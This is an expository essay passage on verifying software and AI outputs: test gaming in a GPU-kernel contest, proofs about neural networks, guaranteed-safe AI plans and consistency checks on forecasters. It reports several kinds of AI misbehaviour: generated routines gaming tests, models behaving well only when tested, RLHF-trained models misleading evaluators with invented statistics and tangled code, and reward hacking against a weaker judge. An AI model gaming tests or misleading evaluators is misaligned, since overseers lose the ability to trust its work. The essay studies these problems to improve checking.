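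Contestants could fairly reply that they did what the contest rewarded, since it ranked entries by speed on known kinds of input. Choosing a faster method for easy inputs is also normal practice. NVIDIA's library for matrix multiplication examines its input and uses a slower method when it cannot guarantee the accuracy of the fast one. But that library tests for a property that makes the fast method safe. A routine that instead looks for signs that a particular generator produced the input may apply its shortcut where it fails.

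The audit used slightly newer versions of some software than the contest did, and it did not rerun the QR failures on a fresh system. Neither weakness is likely to explain the results, because the baseline ran under the same conditions. Fountoulakis and colleagues also audited three similar contests, and altogether 18 of the 20 leading entries failed on new inputs. One of these, in a contest for a different factorisation, failed 85 times and then passed every repeat, and nobody knows why. In the eigenvalue contest, NVIDIA's routine failed the checker on 38 inputs, so even an established library is not a perfectly reliable reference.

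Demmel and colleagues describe what appears to be the same contest. When the hosts invited the fastest contestants to an event, one declined because he had read neither the specification nor the code that his AI model had written. Some of the leading programs crashed when other people ran them on matrix sizes that were not in the tests. Shah and Shrestha (2026) similarly complain in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* that the high success rates reported for systems that generate such routines automatically come from one loose test on a few random inputs.

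### Tests that are harder to game

Demmel and colleagues worked on making tests harder to cheat. They wanted to distinguish ordinary matrix multiplication from Strassen's method, which uses fewer multiplications but adds and subtracts intermediate results, so that small rounding errors appear where the answer should be exactly zero. They first set some rows and columns of the input to zero, which meant that 768 entries of the product should have been zero, and counted how many were not. The ordinary method got all 768 right, while Strassen's got 524 wrong.

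The researchers then tried to cheat the test. A version of Strassen's method that rescales its input first can detect a row of zeros and fill in the right answer, and it passed completely. They then scattered the zeros so that no row was all zeros but 16 entries of the product still had to be zero, and the rescaled version got 14 of them wrong. An audience member at a talk pointed out that a program could replace every tiny result with zero, and a version that did this passed. In response, the researchers changed some of the inputs so that half of the 16 answers were tiny but not zero, and the program got exactly those eight wrong.

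Demmel and colleagues recommend mixing such tests at random inside a single large matrix and using secret seeds for the random numbers, so that nobody can prepare for a particular input. They aim to make recognising a test take so much computation that a program doing so would no longer be fast, but they don't claim to have proved that cheating is impossible.

### Checking every answer at the time of use

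Even the best-designed test on samples has the same limit as KataGo's match record. A user could instead check each answer when it is needed by calculating the contest's two residuals, which don't require a known answer. This would have caught every failure in the audit, since those failures were outputs that the checker rejected. It would also catch failures on inputs the audit never tried, and a program could gain nothing by recognising a test.

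New random samples would also have caught most of the bad routines, but not all. The fourth-ranked entry failed only three times in 1,050 tests. At that rate, 300 random tests would miss the problem about four times in ten.

The main objection to checking everything is the computing time. By the usual count, QR factorisation takes about 4*n*³/3 operations, or 1.4 billion for *n* = 1024. Rebuilding *Q* and calculating both residuals takes about four times as many. Graphics processors multiply matrices faster than they factorise them, so the difference in time would be smaller, but the check would still cancel much of the gain from a fast routine.

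A much faster check uses an idea that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. It multiplies both *A* and *QR* by the same random list of numbers, *x*, and compares the results, which avoids comparing the matrices entry by entry. With the small matrix above and *x* = (1, −1), *Ax* is (2, 2). *Rx* is (2.8, −0.4), and multiplying that by *Q* also gives (2, 2). A similar calculation tests whether *Q* is orthogonal. The two tests together take about 9*n*² steps, less than one per cent of the work of the factorisation. One random list can miss an error, particularly a small one in a single column, so a careful user would try several and reject an answer that came close to the limit.

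Users of a check also need a plan for answers that fail it. Someone using the winning routine could call NVIDIA's instead whenever the check rejects a result. If 14.8 per cent of inputs failed, as in the audit, the average time would be about 1.22 + 0.148 × 131 = 20.6 milliseconds, plus the check. That is about six times faster than the baseline, rather than 107 times. This estimate is rough because the times come from the contest's inputs and the failure rate from the audit's. If one input in a thousand failed, nearly all of the speedup would remain.

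Checking at the time of use cannot make up for a loose tolerance. The deliberately poor routine with 8 binary digits would have passed most of the time on large matrices, without warning users who needed more accuracy. Better error bounds would help. Fountoulakis and colleagues are proving such bounds in a Lean library called VSCL, which had 1.7 million lines in November 2026. They found that only 13 of about 182,000 theorems in Lean's main mathematical library dealt with the accuracy of numerical methods. They also plan a system that would use the bounds to test routines. They argue that matrix arithmetic meets three conditions that Krentsel and co-authors gave for this kind of verification to be practical. For now, VSCL's bounds assume that no number becomes too large or too small for the computer to hold, much the same condition that Turing ignored in 1949.

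### Solving the right equations

The discussion so far concerns whether a program solves its equations accurately, not whether those equations describe the world. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that engineers can check the accuracy of the solution with a high degree of confidence, even though the methods still need work. They regard the validation of mathematical models as the major bottleneck.

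Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can verify or validate a model of nature. They had in mind models that governments used for important decisions, such as those predicting whether radioactive waste buried under Yucca Mountain in Nevada would stay there. They use "verify" to mean "show to be true", which they think is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where everything relevant is stated. A groundwater model is never closed, because it depends on how easily water passes through the rock everywhere, and geologists can measure this only in a few places without digging up the whole region.

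A model that matches observations may still be wrong, because different models can make the same predictions. If a modeller doubles both the amount of rain that soaks into the ground and the ease with which water moves through the rock, a simple steady model still predicts the same water level in every well. But the water now moves twice as fast, so any contamination would reach a river in half the time. Errors can also cancel out, making a faulty model look correct.

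Oreskes and colleagues also criticise the common procedure of fitting a model to half of the data and then "verifying" it with the other half. The second comparison usually fails and the modellers adjust the model again, so they end up fitting it to both halves. They also cite a review of five studies that checked such models years later, which found that none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Some were based on a wrong picture of the underground system, and in other cases conditions had changed unexpectedly.

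They prefer the word "confirmation", which comes in degrees. A model that agrees with many different observations is more likely to be right, but never certain to be. They add that the same is no doubt true of many models in biology, economics and artificial intelligence.

Rykiel (1996) found that ecologists' statements about validation were often mutually exclusive, with some calling it essential and others impossible. Much of the disagreement is over what the word means. NIST uses it to mean fitness for an intended use, which is a weaker claim than truth. Oreskes and colleagues answer that someone still has to decide what counts as good enough, and that a model that meets a regulation is only as safe as the regulation. Their logical argument applies to all scientific knowledge, so it cannot by itself show that groundwater models are worse than others. The failed predictions are stronger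 evidence, because in those cases a good fit to past data was a poor guide to what happened later.

### Scoring weather forecasts

Weather forecasters can test their models far more often than the planners of a waste repository, because they can compare forecasts with the actual weather every day. A simple score is the root mean square error. If a forecast misses the temperature by 1, 2, 0 and 3 degrees on four days, the squares of the errors average 3.5, and the square root of that is about 1.9 degrees. To judge this score, forecasters compare it with that of a method that requires no skill, such as always predicting the average for the time of year.

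The choice of score can matter as much as the forecast. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army predicted whether tornadoes would occur and was right in 2,708 of 2,803 cases, or 96.6 per cent. Critics pointed out that always predicting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2 per cent of the time. Such a forecast would be useless despite its high score, like the sorting program that returns an empty list.

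Forecasters also have to decide what the weather actually was. A thermometer measures the temperature at one place, while a model predicts it for an area many kilometres wide, and large parts of the ocean have few instruments. Weather centres therefore often score forecasts against an "analysis", a best estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere. They calculate it by combining observations with a short model forecast, so the analysis itself depends partly on a model.

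Since 2025, some of the weather forecasts in daily use have come from neural networks, which learned from decades of past analyses how the weather tends to develop and don't solve the equations of the atmosphere. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put one into regular operation in February 2025, and the US weather service followed in December. These forecasts are scored in the same way as the older kind, by comparing them with the actual weather, whatever method produced them. On many measures the learned forecasts have done better, although it is hard to explain why they make a particular prediction. For a fair comparison, developers have to test the networks on years left out of the training data, because a network can do well on years it was trained on and still forecast new weather poorly.

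When the score also guides training, it can distort the forecast. Suppose that a storm will bring 10 millimetres of rain to either town A or town B, with equal chances. A forecast of 10 millimetres for A alone has an average squared error of 0 if right and 100 if wrong, so its expected error is 50. A forecast of 5 millimetres for both towns always has an error of 25. Training on this score therefore favours the second forecast, which describes something that will not happen. Models trained this way tend to produce smooth weather maps and to underestimate the strongest winds in tropical storms, even when they predict the storms' paths well.

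Forecasters can avoid this by issuing many forecasts at once and scoring them as a set. A common score takes the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome, then subtracts half the average distance between the forecasts themselves. If half of the forecasts for town A are 10 millimetres and half are zero, both averages are 5 whether the town gets 10 millimetres or none, so the score is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. The single forecast of 5 millimetres scores 5, which is worse. The European centre trained a second learned model on a score of this kind and began using it in July 2025.

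An average score over many ordinary days contains little information about rare ones. A weather model trained on past decades has no examples of heatwaves hotter than those in its training data, so its good record on other days may not carry over to them. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents did not carry over to adversarial ones. The European and American weather centres continue to run their physical models alongside the learned ones.

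## Proposals to prove AI systems safe against a written specification

Weather centres can improve their models after bad forecasts. Some researchers think learning from failure in this way is too risky for advanced AI, because a system more capable than its makers might do irreparable harm the first time it fails. They want developers to prove beforehand that a system meets a written safety specification, much as Leroy's team proved a compiler correct. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known plan of this kind. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

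Some proponents of such proofs compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. They argue that tests alone cannot make AI similarly reliable. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it.

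### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification within the world model and supplies a certificate that others can check.

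Suppose an AI system controls the drain valve of a 100-litre tank and decides once a minute whether to open or close it. In the world model, between 2 and 5 litres flow in every minute, and an open valve lets out 8. The specification is that the tank never holds more than 100 litres. The verifier only has to confirm that the valve is always open when the tank holds more than 95 litres. If the tank holds 95 litres or less, it cannot pass 100 within a minute. If it holds more, the valve is open and the level falls by at least 3 litres. A tank that starts below 100 litres therefore never exceeds 100, whatever the AI system does when the tank holds 95 litres or less, and even if nobody understands how the system works.

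This world model only has to give a range that contains the real flow, not predict it exactly. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation. If a storm brings 9 litres a minute, more than the model allows, the tank overflows even though the proof is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor that compares the model with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup system if the two don't match.

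"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none at all, through a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges, through hand-written rules for a few limited properties, to a complete statement of everything people might want in every context. Verifiers range from improvised tests to formal proofs. For strong guarantees, the paper calls for a verifier that at least bounds how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not covered.

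In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the bolder claim that such proofs are the only way to guarantee safe and controllable AI of human-level generality. They would require even an inscrutable system to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. They also distinguish a world in which advanced AI happens to be safe from one in which people have excellent reason to expect it to be safe. The claim that only proofs can guarantee safety is nearly true by definition, since little else would count as a guarantee, but it does not follow that anyone can produce the proofs.

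In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described what he called a toy example. A neural network learned to add numbers, an automatic tool turned what it had learned into a Python program, and researchers proved in the verification language Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly. He also proposed making it illegal to build human-level AI without quantitative safety bounds, just as companies may not sell drugs without them.

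### Collision-avoidance networks for drones

Researchers had already proved properties of neural networks in cases where someone could write the property down. The ACAS Xu system advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid other aircraft. Its designers had calculated the best advice for a vast number of situations, but the table took up more than two gigabytes, so they trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it in less than three megabytes.

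Each network takes five numbers: the distance *ρ* to the other aircraft, its direction *θ*, its heading *ψ* relative to the drone's own, and the two speeds *v*₁ (the drone) and *v*₂ (the other aircraft). It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The lowest score wins. In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and three colleagues used a solver called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. (Barrett is also one of the seventeen authors of the guaranteed-safe plan.) One property reads:

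If 1500 ≤ *ρ* ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ *θ* ≤ 0.06, *ψ* ≥ 3.10, *v*₁ ≥ 980 and *v*₂ ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. In words, if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and coming towards the drone, the network must not report that all is well.

A solver can cover every combination of five continuous values, which no number of tests could. Each network has 300 internal units, and each unit outputs its input if the input is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 otherwise. Once the solver fixes which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) on-off combinations, so the solver has to avoid splitting into cases wherever it can.

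A network with two units illustrates splitting. One unit calculates max(0, *x*), the other calculates max(0, *x* − 1), and the network returns the first minus the second. Suppose we want to prove that the result never exceeds 1.5 when *x* is between 0 and 2. Interval arithmetic puts the first unit between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, which gives an upper bound of 2 on the difference, too loose to prove the property. The solver can then split on the second unit. The unit is off when *x* is at most 1, so the result is *x*, and it is on when *x* is greater than 1, so the result is *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. The result never exceeds 1 in either case, so the property holds.

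Reluplex proved the property about oncoming aircraft for 42 of the 45 networks in about eight hours. The researchers left out the other three, which are for aircraft that will not reach the same height for some time. Another property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, was false for nearly all the networks they tried, and the solver found counterexamples.

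These proofs establish only narrow properties. Two aircraft that meet the conditions above approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second apart, too late for any turn to help. The property rules out an absurd answer in a small range of situations. Proving that a drone following the network's advice avoids collisions would also require a model of how aircraft move and how accurate the sensors are.

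Today's tools settle most of the ACAS Xu properties in seconds. They can also handle some image classifiers with millions of internal values, usually to prove that no small change to one particular picture's pixels alters the network's answer. They are far from being able to verify large language models. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that even a small model with a few billion values is far larger than formal tools can usefully verify. He added that tools often treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, so their conclusions are irrelevant to the real model. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that this matters in practice by finding inputs that broke guarantees a verifier had supposedly proved.

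Dalrymple and colleagues can accept most of this, because their plan does not require a proof about the network's internal values. A verifier could check each output before anyone acts on it, as it could check each valve setting of the tank. That moves the difficulty to the other two components, which most critics have focused on.

### What if the world model is wrong?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is the most detailed critique. He argues that people can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world, much as Fetzer had argued about programs. His example is the Mars rover Perseverance, which landed in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that the onboard software had no internal bugs of certain kinds, but nobody proved that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts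 for about a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would leave most of it.

Nora Ammann, one of the seventeen authors, agrees in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that every guarantee concerns a model, but says the model has to be accurate rather than exact. A statement that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be reliable even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. For the same reason, she thinks engineers don't need the complete measurements of starting conditions that Dickson says a proof would require. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that their approach at least makes them explicit.

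They also give a formula for how far a flawed model can be trusted. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, confidence in a proof that covers *n* steps should be at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 90 per cent after 100 steps. For the tank, with one decision a minute, it falls to 24 per cent after a day. Keeping it at 99 per cent for a year would require a model that is wrong only about once in 52 million steps. Ammann therefore suggests proving safety for a short period at a time and requiring a new proof before the system may continue. In some designs the verifier only has to show that a conservative backup controller could still bring the system back to safety, so it needs to look just a step or two ahead.

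A commenter on Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the hope of sound and useful overapproximations "risible", and argued that runtime monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. The argument about monitoring is mistaken, because the guarantee is conditional on the model and the monitor checks that condition. The objection to overapproximations is harder to answer. Anyone can make a model sound by widening its ranges, but a wide enough range makes the proof impossible. If the tank's model allowed an inflow of up to 9 litres, no rule for an 8-litre valve could be proved safe. Another reader asked how anyone would construct such a model of human psychology, to prove that an AI system will not manipulate people. Dalrymple and colleagues propose allowing for a set of possible human behaviours. That would work for some purposes, such as keeping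 a drone away from a pedestrian who might walk in any direction. But if the model allows people to respond to a message in any way, some of the responses will be harmful, and the verifier would have to reject every message.

Dickson also objects that advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the British programme described below, answered that the specification can include probabilities, so the plan needs only a known limit on failures. This is true of the 2024 paper, in which a proved upper bound on the probability of harm counts as a guarantee.

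*On Controllability of AI* (2020) includes a more basic doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories seem completely accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that the specification can forbid a system from leaving those conditions. Goertzel's objection is much less pressing than the others, because nobody expects a new theory of gravity to change how a drone flies.

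### DNA synthesisers and the definition of harm

The two sides have argued most about machines that make DNA to order. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to want a proof that whatever such a machine makes is safe for humans, and estimated that this would take a thousand years of progress in biology. Dickson reasoned that predicting what an unknown virus does would require simulating the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022 a leading team simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

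A reader of Dickson's essay called this partly a straw man, because the 2024 paper mentions synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. That is a much easier specification, since a machine could compare each order with a list of known genomes, and someone could prove that it refuses every match. But Dickson also quotes a passage from the same paper about keeping the risk of harmful applications of any given sequence below a set bound, which is the difficult version. Checking orders against a list is worth doing, although it offers no protection against a pathogen that is not on the list.

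Dalrymple and colleagues admit that harm is vague, with disputed borderline cases. A measurable stand-in for harm would leave gaps for a powerful system to exploit, like the careless sorting specification. AI systems could instead learn specifications from human choices, but even unlimited data often fits several incompatible accounts of what people want. The group's main reply is that nearly every approach to AI safety needs some formal statement of the goal, so this problem is not special to theirs. That is a fair comparison between research programmes, but it gives no reason to think that anyone will solve the problem. They also recommend starting where the specification is simple, for example with computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or AI chips that work only in a permitted place.

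Dickson's last objection is that, even with a flawless proof about a DNA synthesiser, a buyer cannot easily tell whether the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof or has altered wiring or a hidden back door. Checking a chatbot on a distant server is harder still. The proponents have partial remedies, such as hardware that erases its secret keys if someone tampers with it. Ammann now lists the question among the programme's open problems.

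### The British programme changes direction

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program that Dalrymple started at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. The original 2024 plan was to show that powerful AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an electricity grid, behind a "gatekeeper" that lets through only verified outputs. Success was meant to help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

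The programme has since dropped much of that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI models had improved faster than he expected, so there was little point in paying a team to train special ones. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools. It also cancelled the next round of projects on physical systems because it had concluded that companies would make high-risk AI openly available after all. Ammann took over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

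The programme now builds open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write proofs, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects share £22 million for work that ranges from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. An earlier American project had shown that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a manned helicopter, but the proofs took a great deal of expert labour. According to ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, the projects will work in eight-week stages so that they can set more ambitious goals as AI improves. The programme ends in December 2027.

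ARIA made this change before anyone had tried the original idea on a large physical system, so the idea has not been shown to be unworkable. Its most ambitious version remains undemonstrated. The new focus is close to what Dickson expected formal methods to be good for. A program has an exact meaning, so its world model is mostly a description of the processor and of what an attacker can do. Ammann expects trust to depend mostly on the specifications, as it does in Philipp's system. One part of her programme studies how to help people examine the specifications, and another studies how the people affected should decide what the specifications require.

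### A certificate for a patent comparison

Human rules are a good test of how much a specification can cover, because lawyers have already written many of them down. In *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, Koomullil (2026) applied Lean to patents. A patent claim lists the elements of an invention, and a competing product infringes the claim only if it has each element or, under a further legal doctrine, an equivalent of that element.

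In Koomullil's system, a language model or similar program splits the claim into elements and gives each a score between 0 and 1 for how well the product's documents match it. Lean then combines the scores into a coverage percentage that accounts for dependencies between elements. The certificate guarantees that the percentage lies between 0 and 100 and that the system calculated it from the scores by the stated formula. Lean's kernel accepts a placeholder, `sorry`, for a missing proof, so the system also rejects any certificate that relies on axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

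The certificate does not cover the language model's scores, so if the model gives 0.95 to a part that the product doesn't have, Lean will certify a wrong percentage. Koomullil compares the system to a verified calculator, which gets the arithmetic right whatever figures the user enters. The formula also does not directly answer the legal question. If a product has nine of ten equally important elements, and nothing depends on the tenth, the coverage is 90 per cent, but the product does not literally infringe because it lacks one element. Koomullil treats whether a company may sell its product as a separate use, for which the arguments for correctness are still informal sketches. He tested the system only on an invented claim for a memory module, so nobody can yet compare its results with a court's.

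### A German deadline and an American constitutional test

In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) aim to make legal reasoning checkable enough to train AI on it. A language model would translate statutes into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language for law. A small kernel would then check that the result is consistent and satisfies certain constraints. Translating law into code can be valuable by itself, since work with Catala exposed an error in the software that calculates French family benefits. Heydari and Leowald have not yet tested their design against other legal AI systems.

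One starting point for formal verification is the deadlines of German civil law, where the rules leave little room for judgement. Suppose a letter that starts a one-month period arrives on Saturday 31 January 2026. February has no 31st, so the period ends on Saturday the 28th. Because that is a Saturday, the deadline moves to Monday 2 March. A proof kernel can check such a calculation for every possible date.

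The translation can go wrong even here. Heydari and Leowald summarise one rule as saying that a period ends on the day corresponding to "the day preceding the trigger". This is correct if the "trigger" is the first day of the period, which is the day after the letter arrives. A programmer who took it to mean the day of arrival would get a deadline one day too early, such as 9 April instead of 10 April for a letter that arrives on 10 March 2026. Both dates satisfy the two constraints Heydari and Leowald mention, that the deadline must not fall before the trigger or the unadjusted deadline. The example from January wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because both readings give 2 March. An ordinary worked example from a legal textbook would, and they plan to test translations against such examples.

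Their second case is the power of the US Congress to regulate commerce between the states. They list five factors that courts consider when an activity affects this commerce only indirectly, including whether the activity is economic. The kernel can confirm that an argument addresses all five in the right order, but a language model still decides whether growing a particular crop is "economic", and the certificate does not cover that decision. They accept this limit and want the system to mark every point where it used judgement.

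Ordering the factors also requires judgement. In the formal version, if the activity is not economic, the law fails regardless of the other factors. But in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court said it need not adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of non-economic activities. The formal version therefore settles a question the Court left open, and every certificate would depend on that choice.

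Heydari and Leowald expect the uncertain part of the law to shrink, because each court decision settles the next similar case. But one case they cite shows that a higher court can overturn such a settlement. An appeals court held that a dredge, a floating machine for digging up the seabed, was not legally a "vessel", following an earlier ruling about a similar platform. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2005. Until then, a system that had faithfully formalised the earlier ruling would have certified the wrong answer.

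They also call the kernel's verdict a "perfect reward signal" for training, since it cannot reward anything that the kernel does not certify. But in their scheme a translation receives the full reward if it is well formed and passes its tests. The program that puts the German deadline a day early is well formed, so training would reward it if the tests included only letters that arrive on the last day of January.

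## Judging answers when there is no answer key

If a program calculates German legal deadlines a day early, a lawyer can catch the error by testing it on a textbook example. Forecasts about 2035, bail decisions and valuations of unfamiliar chess positions have no answer key or specification to check against. People who must judge such answers can rate them, look for contradictions between them, or have other AI systems search for flaws in them.

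Researchers mostly test these methods on tasks that do have an answer key, which they hide from the judge and use afterwards to count the judge's mistakes. Applying the results to questions without a key therefore requires extrapolation.

### Training on human approval

Companies have trained most chatbots partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a system's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the system so that its answers get high predicted ratings. The raters do not need an answer key, but the system learns to produce whatever they approve of.

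In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affects people's ability to judge a model's answers. In the reading task, a language model received a passage of several thousand words and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on their own inputs. They earned more for correct verdicts. Each group judged answers to 250 questions from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced each answer.

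The researchers used three training signals. One imitated human verdicts on the same kind of reading task. Another imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. There were too few human ratings of programs, so the third signal was whether a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The test results matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched one another.

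| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the evaluators were not simply facing harder questions. After the model was trained on verdicts about the same task, the evaluators were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

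The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and stopped contradicting itself when it argued for a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs that evaluators found hard to read, so they relied on a few tests of their own, which faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the full test suite and the untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent, but only the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's tests.

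The evaluators had not reduced their effort. They used all three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead, its answers improved and it misled people far less often, which suggests that training on the ratings caused the problem.

The models were small even for 2024, and evaluators given an afternoon would have caught more errors. But the time limits were fairly realistic, since much of the feedback companies collect comes from anonymous users who spend about a minute on each comparison.

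The same pattern appeared in a larger model, with an AI system in place of the human rater. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using the approval of a weaker model as the reward. The weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two thirds of the problems. The trained model soon became more accurate than its judge. Its accuracy improved for a while longer and then fell, but its reward kept rising, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers could see this because they had the correct answers. A developer without them would have seen only the rising reward and would not have known when to stop training. The experiment did not include human raters, so it cannot show how easily a model of this strength would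 mislead people.

### Answers that cannot all be right

A judge who cannot tell whether any single answer is right may still notice that two answers contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this into a general test in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The tester needs a rule of the form "if the questions are related in this way, the correct answers must be related in that way", and it must hold whatever the correct answers are.

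The value of a chess position already assumes that both sides will play their best moves, so playing the best move should leave the value unchanged. In a position from a master game, the engine Leela Chess Zero gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but after that move it put Black's chance at 0. A beginner can tell, without understanding the position, that the two estimates and the recommendation cannot all be right. In this case the rook move was a blunder that let White go for checkmate.

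The researchers compared the chess engine Leela's evaluations of 400,000 positions before and after its own recommended move. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the evaluation shifted by more than 0.25 in 0.2 per cent of them. In positions without pawns or castling, turning the board round changes nothing in the game, but Leela's evaluations of the original and turned boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent of 200,000 positions. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the failures by a factor of only three to about seven. A program that looked for contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did, much as a trained attacker found weaknesses in KataGo that ordinary opponents had missed.

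The language models of 2023 were much less consistent when they forecast events. The researchers counted a contradiction as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100 per cent, but they contradicted each other strongly in 10.9 per cent of cases. Its forecasts also contained strong contradictions in 16 per cent of cases about quantities that can only rise or only fall, such as the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year. For Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A, the figure was 58.8 per cent.

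Such a test can reveal errors in legal decisions even when the evaluator doesn't know the right decision. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects, and then to versions of the same suspects with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases, it refused bail to the suspect but granted it after the researchers made the record worse. Lawyers may disagree about who deserves bail, but an additional crime should not improve a suspect's chances. In a separate test, a model predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. When the researchers reworded the fact that most influenced the model's prediction, it reversed half of its "no violation" predictions.

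### Betting against an inconsistent forecaster

Some contradictions are worse than others, and the 2023 tests measured each kind on its own scale. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring them all by the profit a bettor could make from the contradiction whatever happens.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. The researchers treat these numbers as prices that a bettor can change. A bettor who changes the price of an outcome from *a* to *b* earns ln(*b*/*a*) dollars if the outcome happens and ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)) if it does not, and either amount may be negative. The best plan is to move the two prices to 0.4495 and 0.5505, which add up to 1:

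- If the event happens, the bettor gets ln(0.4495/0.5) + ln(0.4495/0.4) = −0.106 + 0.117, or about 0.01.
- If it does not happen, the bettor gets ln(0.5505/0.5) + ln(0.5505/0.6) = 0.096 − 0.086, or about 0.01.

The bettor makes a cent either way. If the forecaster's probabilities had added up to 1, no betting plan could have guaranteed a profit. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also a tenth away from 1, but those probabilities would give the bettor nearly six cents, because an error of the same size is more serious when it is about something almost certain.

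Paleka and colleagues counted a pair of forecasts as a failure if someone could bet against it for a guaranteed profit of a cent or more. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed on 58 per cent of the pairs the researchers made from questions on forecasting websites and 52 per cent of those from news stories.

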